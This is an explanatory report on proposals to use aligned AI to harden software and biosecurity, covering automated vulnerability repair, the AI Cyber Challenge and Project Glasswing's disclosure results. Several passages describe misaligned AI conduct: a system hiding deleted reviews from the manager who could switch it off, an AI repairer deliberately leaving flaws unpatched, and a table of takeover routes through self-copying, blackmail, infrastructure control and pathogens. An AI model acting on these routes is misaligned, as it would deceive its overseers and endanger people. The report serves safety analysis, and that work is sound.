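# Hardening software and biosecurity with aligned AI before reckless systems appear

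## What is the hardening proposal, and what must it achieve?

Hardening means making targets more difficult to attack before an attack comes. In writing on AI risk, the main targets are computer systems, which a hostile AI system could break into, and human populations, which it could infect with a designed pathogen. The hardening proposal gives much of the protective work to AI and assumes that careful developers succeed first, building capable AI systems that reliably do what their developers and users legitimately intend. Months or years later, a less careful developer builds a system that pursues goals nobody meant it to have, possibly against human resistance. Proponents want to use the earlier systems during that interval to fix the vulnerabilities that the later system would exploit.

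An *aligned AI* told to clear a crowded inbox archives the newsletters but asks before deleting a lease. A *misaligned system* trained to raise a shop's customer ratings might learn to delete bad reviews and hide this from the manager who would switch it off. A *careful developer* withholds a system until there is good evidence that it is safe, while a *reckless developer* releases it without that evidence and waits for users to report problems.

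The rest of the vocabulary comes from computer security and can be explained using a house. The *attack surface* is every point at which an intruder could get in or do damage, such as the doors, the windows, the letterbox, and the cleaner who holds a key. A *vulnerability*, or flaw, is a window latch that doesn't quite catch. An *exploit* is a way of working the frame until that latch gives way. If a burglar knows about the latch and its manufacturer does not, the flaw is a *zero-day*, and no replacement part exists. A *patch* is the replacement part, which protects the house only once someone has fitted it. *Hardening* means fitting better latches, as opposed to patrolling the street for burglars.

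### From "free energy" to defensive acceleration

The idea entered the AI safety literature almost as an aside in Paul Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to a list of reasons to expect catastrophe by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI. One dispute concerned the "pivotal act", a single decisive step that a developer would take with powerful AI to end the danger, such as restricting everyone else's access to powerful computers. Christiano thought the search for such an act was misguided. He thought aligned systems could lower the risk in less dramatic ways, by advancing alignment research, demonstrating convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and consuming the "free energy" that an unaligned system might have used to grow explosively. The phrase means whatever a capable newcomer could easily exploit, such as badly guarded computers or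 untapped ways of making money. Christiano gives little support for the idea, which appears under the heading "Mostly stated without argument".

Two months later, *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky, 2022) developed the idea into something closer to a plan. Holden Karnofsky imagines a company, "Magma", that expects to be able to build transformative AI within a year. It has more than six months but less than two years before anyone else has much chance of deploying a similar system. One use he gives for Magma's safe systems is "Defense/deterrence/hardening". Those systems would find and patch flaws, and Magma would give companies and governments tools for spotting dangerous activity. A misaligned system that tried to earn money, gain influence or make weapons would have to compete with aligned systems already doing business. Karnofsky expects some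 deterrence because lower odds of success make an attempt less likely and reduce what an incautious developer could gain from deploying an unsafe system.

Karnofsky attaches an important condition. The safe systems, together with the people and resources behind them, must be at least as powerful in aggregate as the less safe systems that others might deploy. He calls this a moving target. Hardening contains the risk for a while, he says, and Magma uses that time to build stronger safe systems before the cycle repeats. He thinks other uses of aligned AI, including alignment research, could reduce the danger more decisively. *Racing through a minefield* (2022), which Karnofsky published at the end of that year, gave the underlying dilemma its familiar image. A developer who moves too fast may cause a catastrophe, but moving too slowly may let someone less cautious take the lead.

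Karnofsky's later *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* covers less of this than its title suggests. Its four plays are alignment research, standards and monitoring, a successful but careful AI company, and information security at AI developers, whose models a state might try to steal. None of the plays covers hospitals, power grids or pandemic defences. Karnofsky does hope, as in the hardening proposal, that aligned AIs will heavily outnumber misaligned ones. He grants that numbers would not help if attack were so much easier than defence that a few misaligned systems could beat many aligned ones. He finds that plausible, but not the right default guess.

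Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a similar programme because of a different worry. His late-2023 essay "My techno-optimism" argued for *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc, which means developing protective technologies faster than harmful ones. In a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at 8 or 9 per cent. He was just as worried that people would respond to that risk by creating an all-powerful controlling body, "the most powerful Big Brother from which there is no escape". Defensive technology interests him partly because it needs no such body. The interview covered defences against disease and hacking, and ways to identify misinformation without having to trust anyone.

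Joe Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (March 2025) narrows the aim back to misaligned AI and gives the fullest list of what to harden. AI labour could improve the world's cybersecurity, making it harder for a rogue system to copy itself out of its developer's computers or break into other people's. The largest gain here would come if AI could make it cheap to do *formal verification*, which is machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. AI could also watch for rogue activity, and detect and block attempts to manipulate people. Against biological weapons, it could help to produce cheap rapid tests, better disease surveillance, protective equipment, vaccines, and far-UVC lamps, which use ultraviolet light to inactivate airborne germs. The last item is Christiano's, which Carlsmith calls "eating free energy". Ordinary AIs competing in the economy would leave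 less for a rogue one to take. Carlsmith doubts that safety efforts should concentrate on this.

Carlsmith describes the interval more exactly as a "sweet spot", in which AI systems are capable enough to improve safety radically but cannot disempower humanity, given the countermeasures in place. Systems in the sweet spot can do hardening work, and the countermeasures this adds widen the range of capability that counts as the sweet spot, so the proposal is partly self-supporting, at least on paper. Carlsmith is not sure that the sweet spot will exist, or last. He worries that developers may fail to draw out their systems' useful abilities, that time or political will may run short, and that the systems may sabotage the work that matters most for safety. An AI assigned to repair flaws could sabotage hardening by deliberately leaving some for a later system to find, so the proposal needs AI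 that is aligned as well as skilled.

### Why harden when one could police?

In policing, governments go after the attacker by watching for dangerous AI projects, restricting the sale of advanced chips and shutting down developers who break the rules. Where it works, policing is more efficient than hardening because it has to reach only the developers, while hardening has to reach every hospital server and water plant an attacker might target.

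The case for hardening starts from doubt that policing will reach everyone who could build or run dangerous AI. Christiano concedes to Yudkowsky that not building powerful AI is a difficult policy problem, because it requires international coordination that has often failed even when the stakes were clear and the temptation to defect was much smaller. As the cost of building a given system falls, there are also more parties to watch. And once a developer releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, nobody can recall the copies. Hardening a hospital makes it safer whoever attacks it, including human criminals.

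Hardening also needs less agreement. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, note that one actor can often speed up a beneficial use of AI unilaterally, whereas delaying a harmful one may require consensus. Their examples of useful tools include better information security and AI-assisted monitoring for pandemic pathogens. Hardening is politically attractive too, because patching servers doesn't threaten anyone the way a monopoly on powerful computers would. Christiano observes that a developer with enough hard power to keep such computers from everyone else could also dictate a new world order, and that existing states would correctly see that developer as a threat to their existence.

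None of these writers offers hardening as a replacement for restraint. Carlsmith thinks the ability to hold back AI development is extremely important even if AI labour helps a great deal. He also reports a stricter view from the leadership of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. They believe AI labour will be unhelpful or unsafe without radical progress on alignment, which will require enhanced human researchers and probably a sustained global pause until those researchers are available. Anyone who accepts this view will see little use in the hardening proposal, because it depends on capable and trustworthy AI workers that would not be available in time.

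In practice, hardening and policing overlap. Carlsmith and Karnofsky both list monitoring for rogue AI under hardening, though its purpose is to find the attacker. In synthesis screening, companies that make DNA to order check both the sequence and the customer. This withholds a dangerous ingredient and may also expose the person who asked for it.

### What a misaligned system would seek

Hardening defences in advance requires some idea of where attacks will come. The proposal therefore assumes, as *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* states explicitly, that the routes to an AI takeover are "somewhat definable and consistent". They involve exploiting flaws in computer systems, manipulating people, rapidly acquiring resources and controlling critical infrastructure. In Karnofsky's sketch of how these might combine, a misaligned system with free access to the internet exploits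 security holes, copies itself until its effective population rivals the human one, and recruits people to act for it. The table pairs each likely aim with the defence meant to block it.

| What the system seeks | How it might get it | Defence meant to deny it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Breaking into other people's machines; copying itself out of its developer's | Repair of software flaws; formal verification of critical code; tighter security at AI developers |
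| Money and influence | Theft, fraud, trading, paid work | Repair of financial software; competition from aligned systems |
| Control of infrastructure | Taking over the computers that run power, water or transport | Repair, verification or rewriting of the control software |
| A pathogen | Ordering made-to-order DNA; finding people to do the laboratory work | Synthesis screening; early detection; vaccines, masks and clean air |
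| Human helpers | Persuasion, payment, blackmail | Tools that detect and block manipulation |

The rows of the table are connected. A system that cannot steal computing power can rent it if it has money, and it can earn money by doing ordinary work under a false name. Software patches cannot prevent this, and competition from aligned systems would reduce the profits without eliminating them. The pathogen row is different because a pathogen adds nothing to a system's resources. A system could use one to kill or threaten people who might otherwise resist, and the defences against it have to protect people physically in their homes and workplaces, which software updates cannot do.

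### Three tests

Whether hardening works as its proponents hope depends on how much it reduces exposure to attack, how soon it does so, and how capable an attacker it can stop.

A count of repaired flaws is a poor measure of security by itself, because attackers choose where to strike. Defenders also need to know what an attacker can still reach, and what it can do from there. Suppose that an organisation has 1,000 possible points of entry, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being open. The chance that an intruder finds at least one open is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 per cent. If repairs make every point ten times safer, the chance falls only to about 63 per cent. A further tenfold improvement brings it to about 10 per cent. The first round of repairs would have removed nine-tenths of the expected trouble from random breakdowns, but most of the benefit against a patient intruder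 comes from the second. This example simplifies heavily, since real weaknesses cluster and a well-built system puts several barriers in a row, which shifts the odds back towards the defender.

Karnofsky's scenario allows between six months and two years to put protections in place, not just invent them. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that small gains in speed could matter greatly if they let a protective capability arrive before the dangerous one it counters. They guess that extra effort might bring forward the most commercially attractive applications by only weeks or months, and neglected ones by many months or even years.

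Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026), a response to an AI model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, gives a less comfortable forecast. It predicts that in the long run AI will find and fix flaws as a normal part of software development, making software much more secure. Before that, it predicts a deluge of attacks and updates, because many systems cannot be patched, many others never are, and finding and exploiting a flaw seems easier than finding and fixing it. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for using Mythos for defence, is an attempt to shorten this period. If the forecast is right, a reckless system may appear before the dangerous period ends, too early for the long-run improvement in security to help.

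The final limit on hardening is the attacker's capability. Karnofsky claims only that hardening makes trouble harder for misaligned systems "with similar capabilities" to the aligned ones. Christiano goes further and sees very little chance that humanity would keep meaningful control of its future if incredibly powerful unaligned systems were running on a server farm somewhere. Much then depends on how quickly one side can pull ahead. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that if every AI grows exponentially, existing ratios of power persist. If growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens, and after a sudden leap whoever made it could take everything. A widening lead would help careful developers if they were in front and stayed there, but if a reckless developer made the leap, it would ruin a defence that depended on rough parity. Buterin and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo have since disagreed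 about how well a hardened world would hold up.

Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI* observes that a software system designed and operated by an ideal defender would have no vulnerabilities, so even an ideal attacker could not break in. But it adds that important systems are often misconfigured or running out-of-date software, despite decades of effort. Biology has no equivalent of this ideal system, because nobody can rewrite the human body to keep out every pathogen. Defenders against disease must aim for the more modest goal of noticing an outbreak early and slowing its spread until it dies out.

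## How well can AI find and repair software flaws?

Researchers have tested software repair more directly than any other part of the hardening proposal. A repair system is given a program, some evidence of a flaw (such as an input that makes the program crash), and often a set of tests. It must change the source code to remove the flaw while leaving everything else working. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) explains that this is harder than ordinary bug fixing because a security fix has to cope with whatever an attacker might try, not just the inputs that users normally supply. More ambitious systems also find the flaws, so the whole process runs without a person.

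### From suspect code to finished patch

Suppose a photo viewer sets aside 64 bytes of memory for the name of the camera that took a picture. Each photo file includes the length of its camera name, and the viewer copies that many characters without checking that they fit. A file with a 5,000-character camera name will overwrite whatever is stored next in memory, and an attacker who picks those characters carefully may be able to run commands on the computer. This is a buffer overflow, one of the oldest kinds of vulnerability.

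A repair system first has to choose where to look in a program that may have millions of lines. Static analysis tools search code for dangerous patterns without running it. They would probably flag code that copies data without checking its length, but they raise many false alarms. A language model can read the flagged passages and discard those that look harmless. If a developer has just changed the program, the system can start from the change. *PatchIsland* (2026) notes that the flaw may still lie elsewhere, because a change may only switch on a feature that exposes an old mistake.

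Next the system needs a *proof of vulnerability*, an input that triggers the flaw. The standard way to get one is *fuzzing*, running a program repeatedly on generated inputs, usually random variations on a few valid files. A small adapter called a harness passes each input directly to the code under test, and a checker called a sanitizer halts the program as soon as it accesses memory it shouldn't. Modern fuzzers also record which parts of the code each input reaches and keep those that reach new code. In the photo viewer, a random change will eventually alter the bytes that encode the length of the camera name, and the sanitizer will report an overflow.

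Fuzzing works poorly when almost every random change produces an invalid file. If the viewer has to decompress the file first, a changed byte usually spoils the compression, and the program rejects the file before reading the camera name. A language model can read the code, work out the format and write a short script that builds a properly compressed file with an absurdly long name. Even if that file doesn't trigger the flaw, it gives the fuzzer a better starting point. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in the survey paper *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), found that AI systems got past compression, web-address encoding and complicated text patterns in this way. The systems failed when an input had to survive several steps of encryption, because the models' small errors accumulated.

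The crash report shows where the program failed, which may be far from the mistake. The viewer crashes in a general-purpose copying routine, but the fault lies in the code that read the length without checking it. Some systems therefore have a separate diagnosis component, and several of these compare multiple crashing inputs to see what they have in common. A language model then drafts a patch from the crash report, the relevant code and a record of earlier failed attempts. A good patch for the viewer would compare the stated length with the 64 bytes available before copying anything.

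To test the patch, the system rebuilds the program, tries the crashing input again and usually runs the project's own tests. If something fails, the system gives the model details of the failure and the model tries again. More thorough systems also try other crashing inputs, run a fuzzer on the patched program for a few minutes, or use a language model to judge whether the patch fixes the cause. They also remove duplicates before submission, since one mistake can produce hundreds of different crashes and the maintainer wants one patch.

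### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest public test of such systems was the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, had shown machines finding, exploiting and patching flaws without human help, but in simplified programs on a controlled testbed (*ATLANTIS*, 2025). The AI Cyber Challenge used real open-source software, and the main AI companies supplied language models. Forty-two teams entered, and a semifinal in August 2024 reduced them to seven. The semifinal systems found 37 per cent of the planted flaws and patched 25 per cent, according to DARPA's announcement of the final results, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

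The semifinal's scoring rules penalised systems that were better at repair than at discovery, because a team could score for a patch only if its own system had also proved the flaw. For the final, the organisers tested each patch against every team's proofs.

That final, whose results DARPA announced in August 2025, lasted about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credits, and could not intervene after deploying its system. The organisers set 53 challenges, 48 of which counted towards the score, in widely used programs such as curl, which transfers data over the internet, and Wireshark, which inspects network traffic. They planted 63 flaws in these. Most were new, though modelled on historical flaws, so that a language model could not have memorised the answers. The systems had 12 hours for each challenge that covered a whole program and six for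 each that covered a recent change.

Scoring favoured patches, which save a maintainer the most work. A patch earned up to six points, a proof of vulnerability up to two, and a correct verdict on a static-analysis warning up to one. Teams could gain up to seven more by correctly linking the evidence about a single flaw, but lost points if any link was wrong. Points for proofs, patches and verdicts declined with time, to half at the deadline. The organisers then multiplied each challenge's total by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of the team's submissions that were accurate. A team with 90 per cent accuracy lost almost nothing, and one with 50 per cent lost only about 6 per cent. This penalty is lenient compared with everyday work, where a maintainer would probably stop reading a stranger's patches after finding half of them wrong.

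Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent). Some published rates are lower, at 77 and 61 per cent, because DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws as 70 and later corrected it to 63. DARPA describes the 68 per cent as a share of the flaws "identified", but it must be a share of all the planted flaws, because 43 is 80 per cent of the 54 found.

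These totals pool the results of all seven systems, so a flaw counts as found if any of them caught it. Even the winner, Team Atlanta, fell short of the totals, because its system failed silently on every challenge from one Java project. The improvement over the semifinal is still large, but not all of it reflects better systems, because the two rounds had different budgets, rules and flaws.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these, six in C programs and 12 in Java programs, and 11 patches for them. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with patches for 12. Most of the Java flaws on their list let an input exhaust the program's memory or call stack, which can crash a service but does not by itself let an intruder take it over.

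DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per competition task and the average time to submit a patch at 45 minutes. It compared that cost with the bounties companies pay outside researchers for reporting flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. But the $152 figure understates the cost of repair. According to Zhang and colleagues' analysis, the seven teams spent about $355,000 on computing and language models, or roughly $8,300 for each planted flaw patched. A single system would cost less to run, because the seven teams duplicated much of one another's work, but neither the $152 nor the $8,300 includes the two years of engineering spent building the systems.

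### Why reliability decided the ranking

Zhang and colleagues analysed the final using the teams' code and the organisers' records, and consulted all seven teams. One co-author, Taesoo Kim, belongs to the winning team, Team Atlanta, though the main findings are not especially favourable to it.

They first measured how hard the planted flaws had been by trying basic methods one at a time in laboratory conditions. Each method worked on about half of the 63 flaws. Ordinary fuzzing, with no language model, triggered 34, including 30 of the 40 in C but only four of the 23 in Java, where programs tend to expect more elaborately structured input. Two simple agents then tried to repair the flaws, given an input that crashed the program. MultiRetrieval, a basic loop that searches the code and writes patches, correctly repaired 31, and Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, repaired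 33. Many flaws needed only a textbook repair, such as adding a missing length check, and a few were artificial backdoors labelled with the word "flag", which an agent could delete.

The competing systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing alone had missed, 15 of them in challenges where a recent change narrowed the search. They also repaired 16 flaws that neither simple agent could, but failed to repair nine that the simple agents could. In one of those nine cases, a component of Team Atlanta's system could write the patch, but the system allowed 30 minutes for each flaw, and compiling Wireshark took most of that.

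Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points, nearly 80 per cent more than second-placed Trail of Bits, largely because its system kept running. Wireshark's compiled test programs took up about a terabyte of disk space, which probably brought down the systems of both Trail of Bits and third-placed Theori. Theori would have come second without the penalty for its inaccurate submissions. Another team lost most of its patch points because of a bug in its submission code. The last-placed system, Lacrosse, ran out of memory on the machine that assigned its work, and ended up with more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that used only the basic techniques but ran reliably would have finished in the top three.

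This is mostly encouraging for the hardening proposal, because money and practice can prevent failures like a full disk. But the contest contained few difficult flaws, so it provides less evidence about those. Nobody repaired seven of the Java flaws, four of which were infinite loops. A program stuck in a loop leaves little evidence of where it went wrong, and the repair systems relied heavily on crash reports. The organisers also supplied a harness for every scored challenge and excluded five programs that lacked one. Plenty of software outside the contest has no harness, and somebody would have to write one before fuzzing could begin.

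### Patches that pass every test and are still wrong

The most worrying result in Zhang and colleagues' analysis is that many patches passed every automatic check but were still judged wrong when security experts read them. The experts judged 20 of Claude Code's 53 such patches (38 per cent) to be wrong, and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (46 per cent).

Agents often treated only the symptom. When a loop never ended, for example, they would cap the number of repetitions and leave the faulty logic in place. In Mongoose, a networking library, agents patched the files named in the crash report but missed the combined copy of the code that the program used. Other patches stopped the crash but damaged something that the project's tests did not cover. One made an image library produce the wrong colours along the edges of pictures. Another removed a line that released memory, so the program leaked memory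 instead.

The finalists' systems generally did better than these simple agents. The contest scored about 84 per cent of Team Atlanta's patches and 79 per cent of Trail of Bits' as accurate, and Zhang and colleagues infer that the other 16 to 21 per cent were wrong. The true share of wrong patches may be lower, because the contest also marked surplus patches as inaccurate. Shellphish, a university team, reached 100 per cent accuracy, perhaps because its system fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting the patch. But it earned less than a third as many patch points as the winner, so its accuracy may be partly due to submitting fewer patches.

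People get security patches wrong too. A 2017 study by Li and Paxson found that about 7 per cent of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the vulnerability completely. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a broader survey of AI and software flaws, cites this figure as a benchmark from before language models. The comparison is rough, since the AI figures also count as failures patches that removed the vulnerability but broke something else.

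The difference between these error rates matters a good deal to a defender. In the earlier example, an organisation has 1,000 possible points of entry, each with a 1 per cent chance of being open. If AI finds and patches the flaw behind every open one, but one patch in five leaves the flaw usable, an intruder's chance of finding a way in falls from near certainty to about 86 per cent. If only 7 per cent of patches fail, it falls to about 50 per cent. Even with every flaw found, the organisation would remain badly exposed unless patches failed less often than in either case.

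Honest mistakes in patches would also help hide the sabotage that Carlsmith worries about. A patch designed to leave a vulnerability open can pass the same tests as one that leaves it open by mistake. As long as such mistakes are common, a reviewer who finds a bad patch has little reason to suspect sabotage.

The simple agents in this experiment used a language model from February 2025, and newer models are far more capable. Lbath and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fixed between 81 and 84 per cent of the flaws in a benchmark of real vulnerabilities. These figures do not measure how many apparently successful patches are wrong, and progress on that problem is less clear. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) finds that agents without strong clues to a flaw's origin still tend to make shallow edits that suppress the failure, and that even developers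 who know the code often make the same mistake.

The proposed remedy is an agent called Kumushi, which gathers evidence from the running program, ranks the places where the flaw might have originated, and directs the language model to the most likely ones. In automated tests on 178 flaws in C and C++ programs, it beat earlier specialised repair agents but only matched a leading commercial coding agent. A patch can pass automated tests without fixing the flaw, so experts also assessed the patches.

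A language model could take over some of that reading. In one benchmark that Lbath and colleagues cite, a model's assessments of patches matched a careful human reader's 85 per cent of the time. That level of agreement would be useful for sorting many patches, but it is too low for approving changes to a hospital's software without human review.

### What the laboratories' repair tools have shown

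By late 2026 the leading AI companies were running repair systems on real software, but most of the evidence about how well these systems work comes from the companies themselves. In a survey that has not been peer reviewed, Lbath and colleagues graded each published result on the strength of its evidence. A developer's unsupported claim gets the lowest grade, a report with details that an outsider could check gets the next, and independent confirmation gets the highest. AI agents did most of the reading, drawing on a collection of more than 50,000 sources, and two of the authors reviewed the ratings.

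This section concludes that by October 2025 AI agents had found, proved and patched vulnerabilities in real software without human intervention. The evidence is strongest for finding flaws. Outside firms confirmed 90.6 per cent of the 1,752 assessed findings from Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model behind Project Glasswing. Outsiders can partly check the reports behind the best results for writing patches, but the best results for systems judging their own patches rest mostly on the developers' word. The table lists the main results for repair and also includes Google's Big Sleep, which looks for flaws and reports them to the maintainers.

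| System | What it does | Result | Who stands behind the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep (Google) | Finds flaws | 82 of 87 reported flaws fixed by October 2026 | Google, on a public tracker |
| CodeMender (Google) | Writes and checks patches | 72 security fixes contributed to open-source projects by October 2025 | Google |
| Defense Factory (OpenAI) | Finds and repairs flaws for partners | 0.53 per cent of fixes rolled back | OpenAI |
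| Claude Code (Anthropic), 2025 version | General coding agent, tested on repair | 33 of 63 planted flaws repaired; 20 of 53 patches that passed all tests were wrong | Independent test by Zhang and colleagues |
| PortGPT (academic) | Adapts existing fixes to older versions of Linux | All submitted fixes accepted | Linux maintainers |
| Patch the Planet (Trail of Bits) | AI-written patches with human review | 69 per cent of patches accepted | Maintainers of the projects |

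CodeMender's 72 fixes show that it can write patches that software projects will accept. Working out its failure rate would also require knowing how many patches it drafted and how many later proved faulty. Google says the system tests whether each patch fixes the root cause and whether it has side effects, and forwards only the patches that pass.

Lbath and colleagues treat the Defense Factory figure as evidence that AI patches had reached an expert standard by September 2026, but it is better evidence that the patches rarely break anything. It looks like a failure rate, but it counts rollbacks, and engineers roll back a change when users complain or a service stops working. If a patch stops a crash but leaves the vulnerability open, nobody has a reason to remove the patch until someone finds the vulnerability. The errors that experts caught in Claude Code's patches were often of this kind,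 and a rollback count would miss them.

Anthropic's best-known results with Mythos Preview are about finding and exploiting flaws. The most informative figure on repair for any of the company's tools therefore comes from the independent test of Claude Code, though it is also the most dated. Maintainers' decisions give some outside evidence on the other systems. PortGPT's perfect record comes from an easier job, since a person had already worked out each fix for a newer version of Linux. The 69 per cent for Patch the Planet is probably closer to what a maintainer should expect from new patches, even when people check them first. Acceptance doesn't prove that a patch is correct, because maintainers can miss the same subtle faults that automated tests miss.

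AI became good at finding software flaws before it became good at repairing them. Lbath and colleagues estimate that AI agents working alone matched experts' accuracy at finding flaws by August 2025 and at patching them by September 2026. They suspect that part of this gap isn't real, because few developers publish how many of their patches hold up. Attackers can use a tool that finds and proves flaws just as well as defenders can, but they have little use for one that writes patches, so any real delay favours attackers.

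The accuracy figures for finding flaws also leave out the flaws a system missed, which nobody can count in ordinary software. They measure only the share of reported flaws that turn out to be real. The AI Cyber Challenge is an exception because its organisers knew which flaws they had planted, and the seven systems together missed nine of the 63.

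## How fast do repairs reach the machines that need them?

A good patch protects a hospital only after several people have acted on it. The software's maintainers have to accept that the flaw is real, add the fix to their code and release a new version. Companies that build the software into their own products have to release updates too, and then somebody has to install them. AI has sped up the discovery of flaws much more than it has sped up these later steps.

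### From report to release

The data-transfer program curl, one of the targets in the AI Cyber Challenge, is a good example because its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes openly about how the project handles flaws. Curl has about 20 billion installed copies, according to *Mythos har hittat defekt i Curl*, a Swedish news report from Elektroniktidningen.

*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how the curl project handles a security flaw, starting with a private report. The finder usually gets a reply within an hour. A team of seven maintainers then spends a few hours to several days checking the claim, and dismisses most reports at this stage. If the flaw is real, the team and the finder agree on its severity and draft a patch. The patch normally goes out with the next scheduled release, which is never more than eight weeks away. About a week before the release,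 the team privately warns the people who package curl for Linux and similar operating systems so they can prepare their own updates. On release day, the team publishes the new version, an explanation of the flaw and a CVE number, the standard identifier for a published vulnerability.

Few projects are this well organised. TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026) notes that some critical open-source projects have only a handful of unpaid maintainers, and others have none.

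Keeping the flaw private until a patch is ready is called *coordinated disclosure*. Finders usually set a deadline so that maintainers can't ignore a report indefinitely. By convention, they publish the details 90 days after discovery or about 45 days after a patch appears, whichever comes first. The 45 days give users time to install the patch before the details are public.

### Why a patch reveals the flaw

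Attackers can find a flaw before its details are published by comparing the old version of a program with the new one. Suppose the maintainers of the photo viewer described earlier add a line that rejects camera names longer than 64 bytes. Anyone who reads that line can guess that longer names used to cause an overflow, and build a file that exploits any copy without the patch. If the source code is secret, an attacker can compare the compiled programs instead, which takes more skill. AI models that can read code and write exploits make both jobs quicker.

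The curl team tries to limit this exposure. It adds fixes for minor flaws to its public code without mentioning security, and holds back fixes for serious ones until about 48 hours before the release. It can't wait longer because its testing system works only on public code. A project can also reveal a flaw by accident. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, told TechTarget that someone publicly fixed the bug in Log4j, a widely used Java component, without realising it was a security problem. He said everyone else scrambled once they understood how bad it was.

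Keeping a flaw secret also gives maintainers less time to fix it than it used to. Elektroniktidningen's *Svenska projektet får använda förbjudna LLM:en* describes AI-assisted bug reports arriving within hours of a code release, from several people at once. If several people report the same flaw, the maintainers have to assume that an attacker has found it too. By November 2026 the curl team was handling reports of minor vulnerabilities in public, partly so that outsiders could help.

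### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let defenders find and fix flaws before models as capable as Claude Mythos Preview became widely available. About 50 organisations that build or maintain important software received the model to scan their own code. Anthropic extended the scheme in June to about 150 more, including organisations in power, water and healthcare, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and this part of the scheme has the most detailed public record.

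Six outside security firms check the model's findings. They reproduce each flaw and reassess its severity. If the flaw is real and has no fix yet, a detailed report goes to the maintainers. Anthropic sends unchecked findings directly to some maintainers who prefer to receive them that way. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave the results for serious flaws as of 22 May.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
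|---|---|
| The model rated them high or critical | 6,202 |
| People checked them | 1,752 |
| The checkers confirmed that they were real | 1,587 |
| The checkers confirmed that they were high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic reported them to maintainers | about 530 |
| Maintainers patched them | 75 |

Maintainers had patched 14 per cent of the serious flaws reported to them, or about 1 per cent of those the model had rated as serious. The last two rows are not strictly a subset of the rows above, because Anthropic had also reported about 175 findings that only the model had rated as serious. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

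Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still well inside the 90-day period. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic has to search for the patches and probably misses some. The company also acknowledged that its reports were adding to the load on an already overloaded system. Several maintainers had said they were severely short of capacity, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but if that average covers only flaws that already had patches, it leaves out the slowest cases.

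Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, thought there was "something fishy" about the data and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. Anthropic's public ledger partly answers his objection. It contains a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding the company has reported or plans to report, so outsiders can later check that the published details match the original. The fingerprints don't help anyone judge the findings while they remain secret.

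### What had changed by November

Later counts make it possible to test Anthropic's explanation. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) and *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (Help Net Security, 2026) report the May totals for flaws of every severity. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) gives the equivalent figures for 2 November, which include findings from other Claude models.

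| All severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The patched share of reported flaws doubled, from 6 to 12 per cent. But by November the 90 days had run out for everything Anthropic had reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those 1,596 reports, about 60 per cent would still have had no known patch after more than five months. The early date of the May count therefore explains only part of the shortfall. Unannounced patches and flaws that maintainers considered too trivial to fix may explain some of the rest.

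The backlog of unreviewed candidates grew too. Between the two dates, outside firms reviewed about 27 candidates a day while the models added about 91. At that pace, the firms would need roughly three years to clear the existing backlog, even if the models found nothing new.

Anthropic acknowledged in October that human validation was slowing it down. It launched OSS Scanner, a service that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), the company had already sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk. The November dashboard lists only 3,225 direct reports. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) attributes the drop to many reports that duplicated the company's other findings and some that Anthropic withdrew.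 Maintainers had presumably already spent time on some of those reports.

The curl project joined OSS Scanner and received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email on 5 November. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that three were not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its recommended change would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. About two weeks after the email, 11 of the bugs were still open. Stenberg was glad to have real bugs reported, but said the project might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

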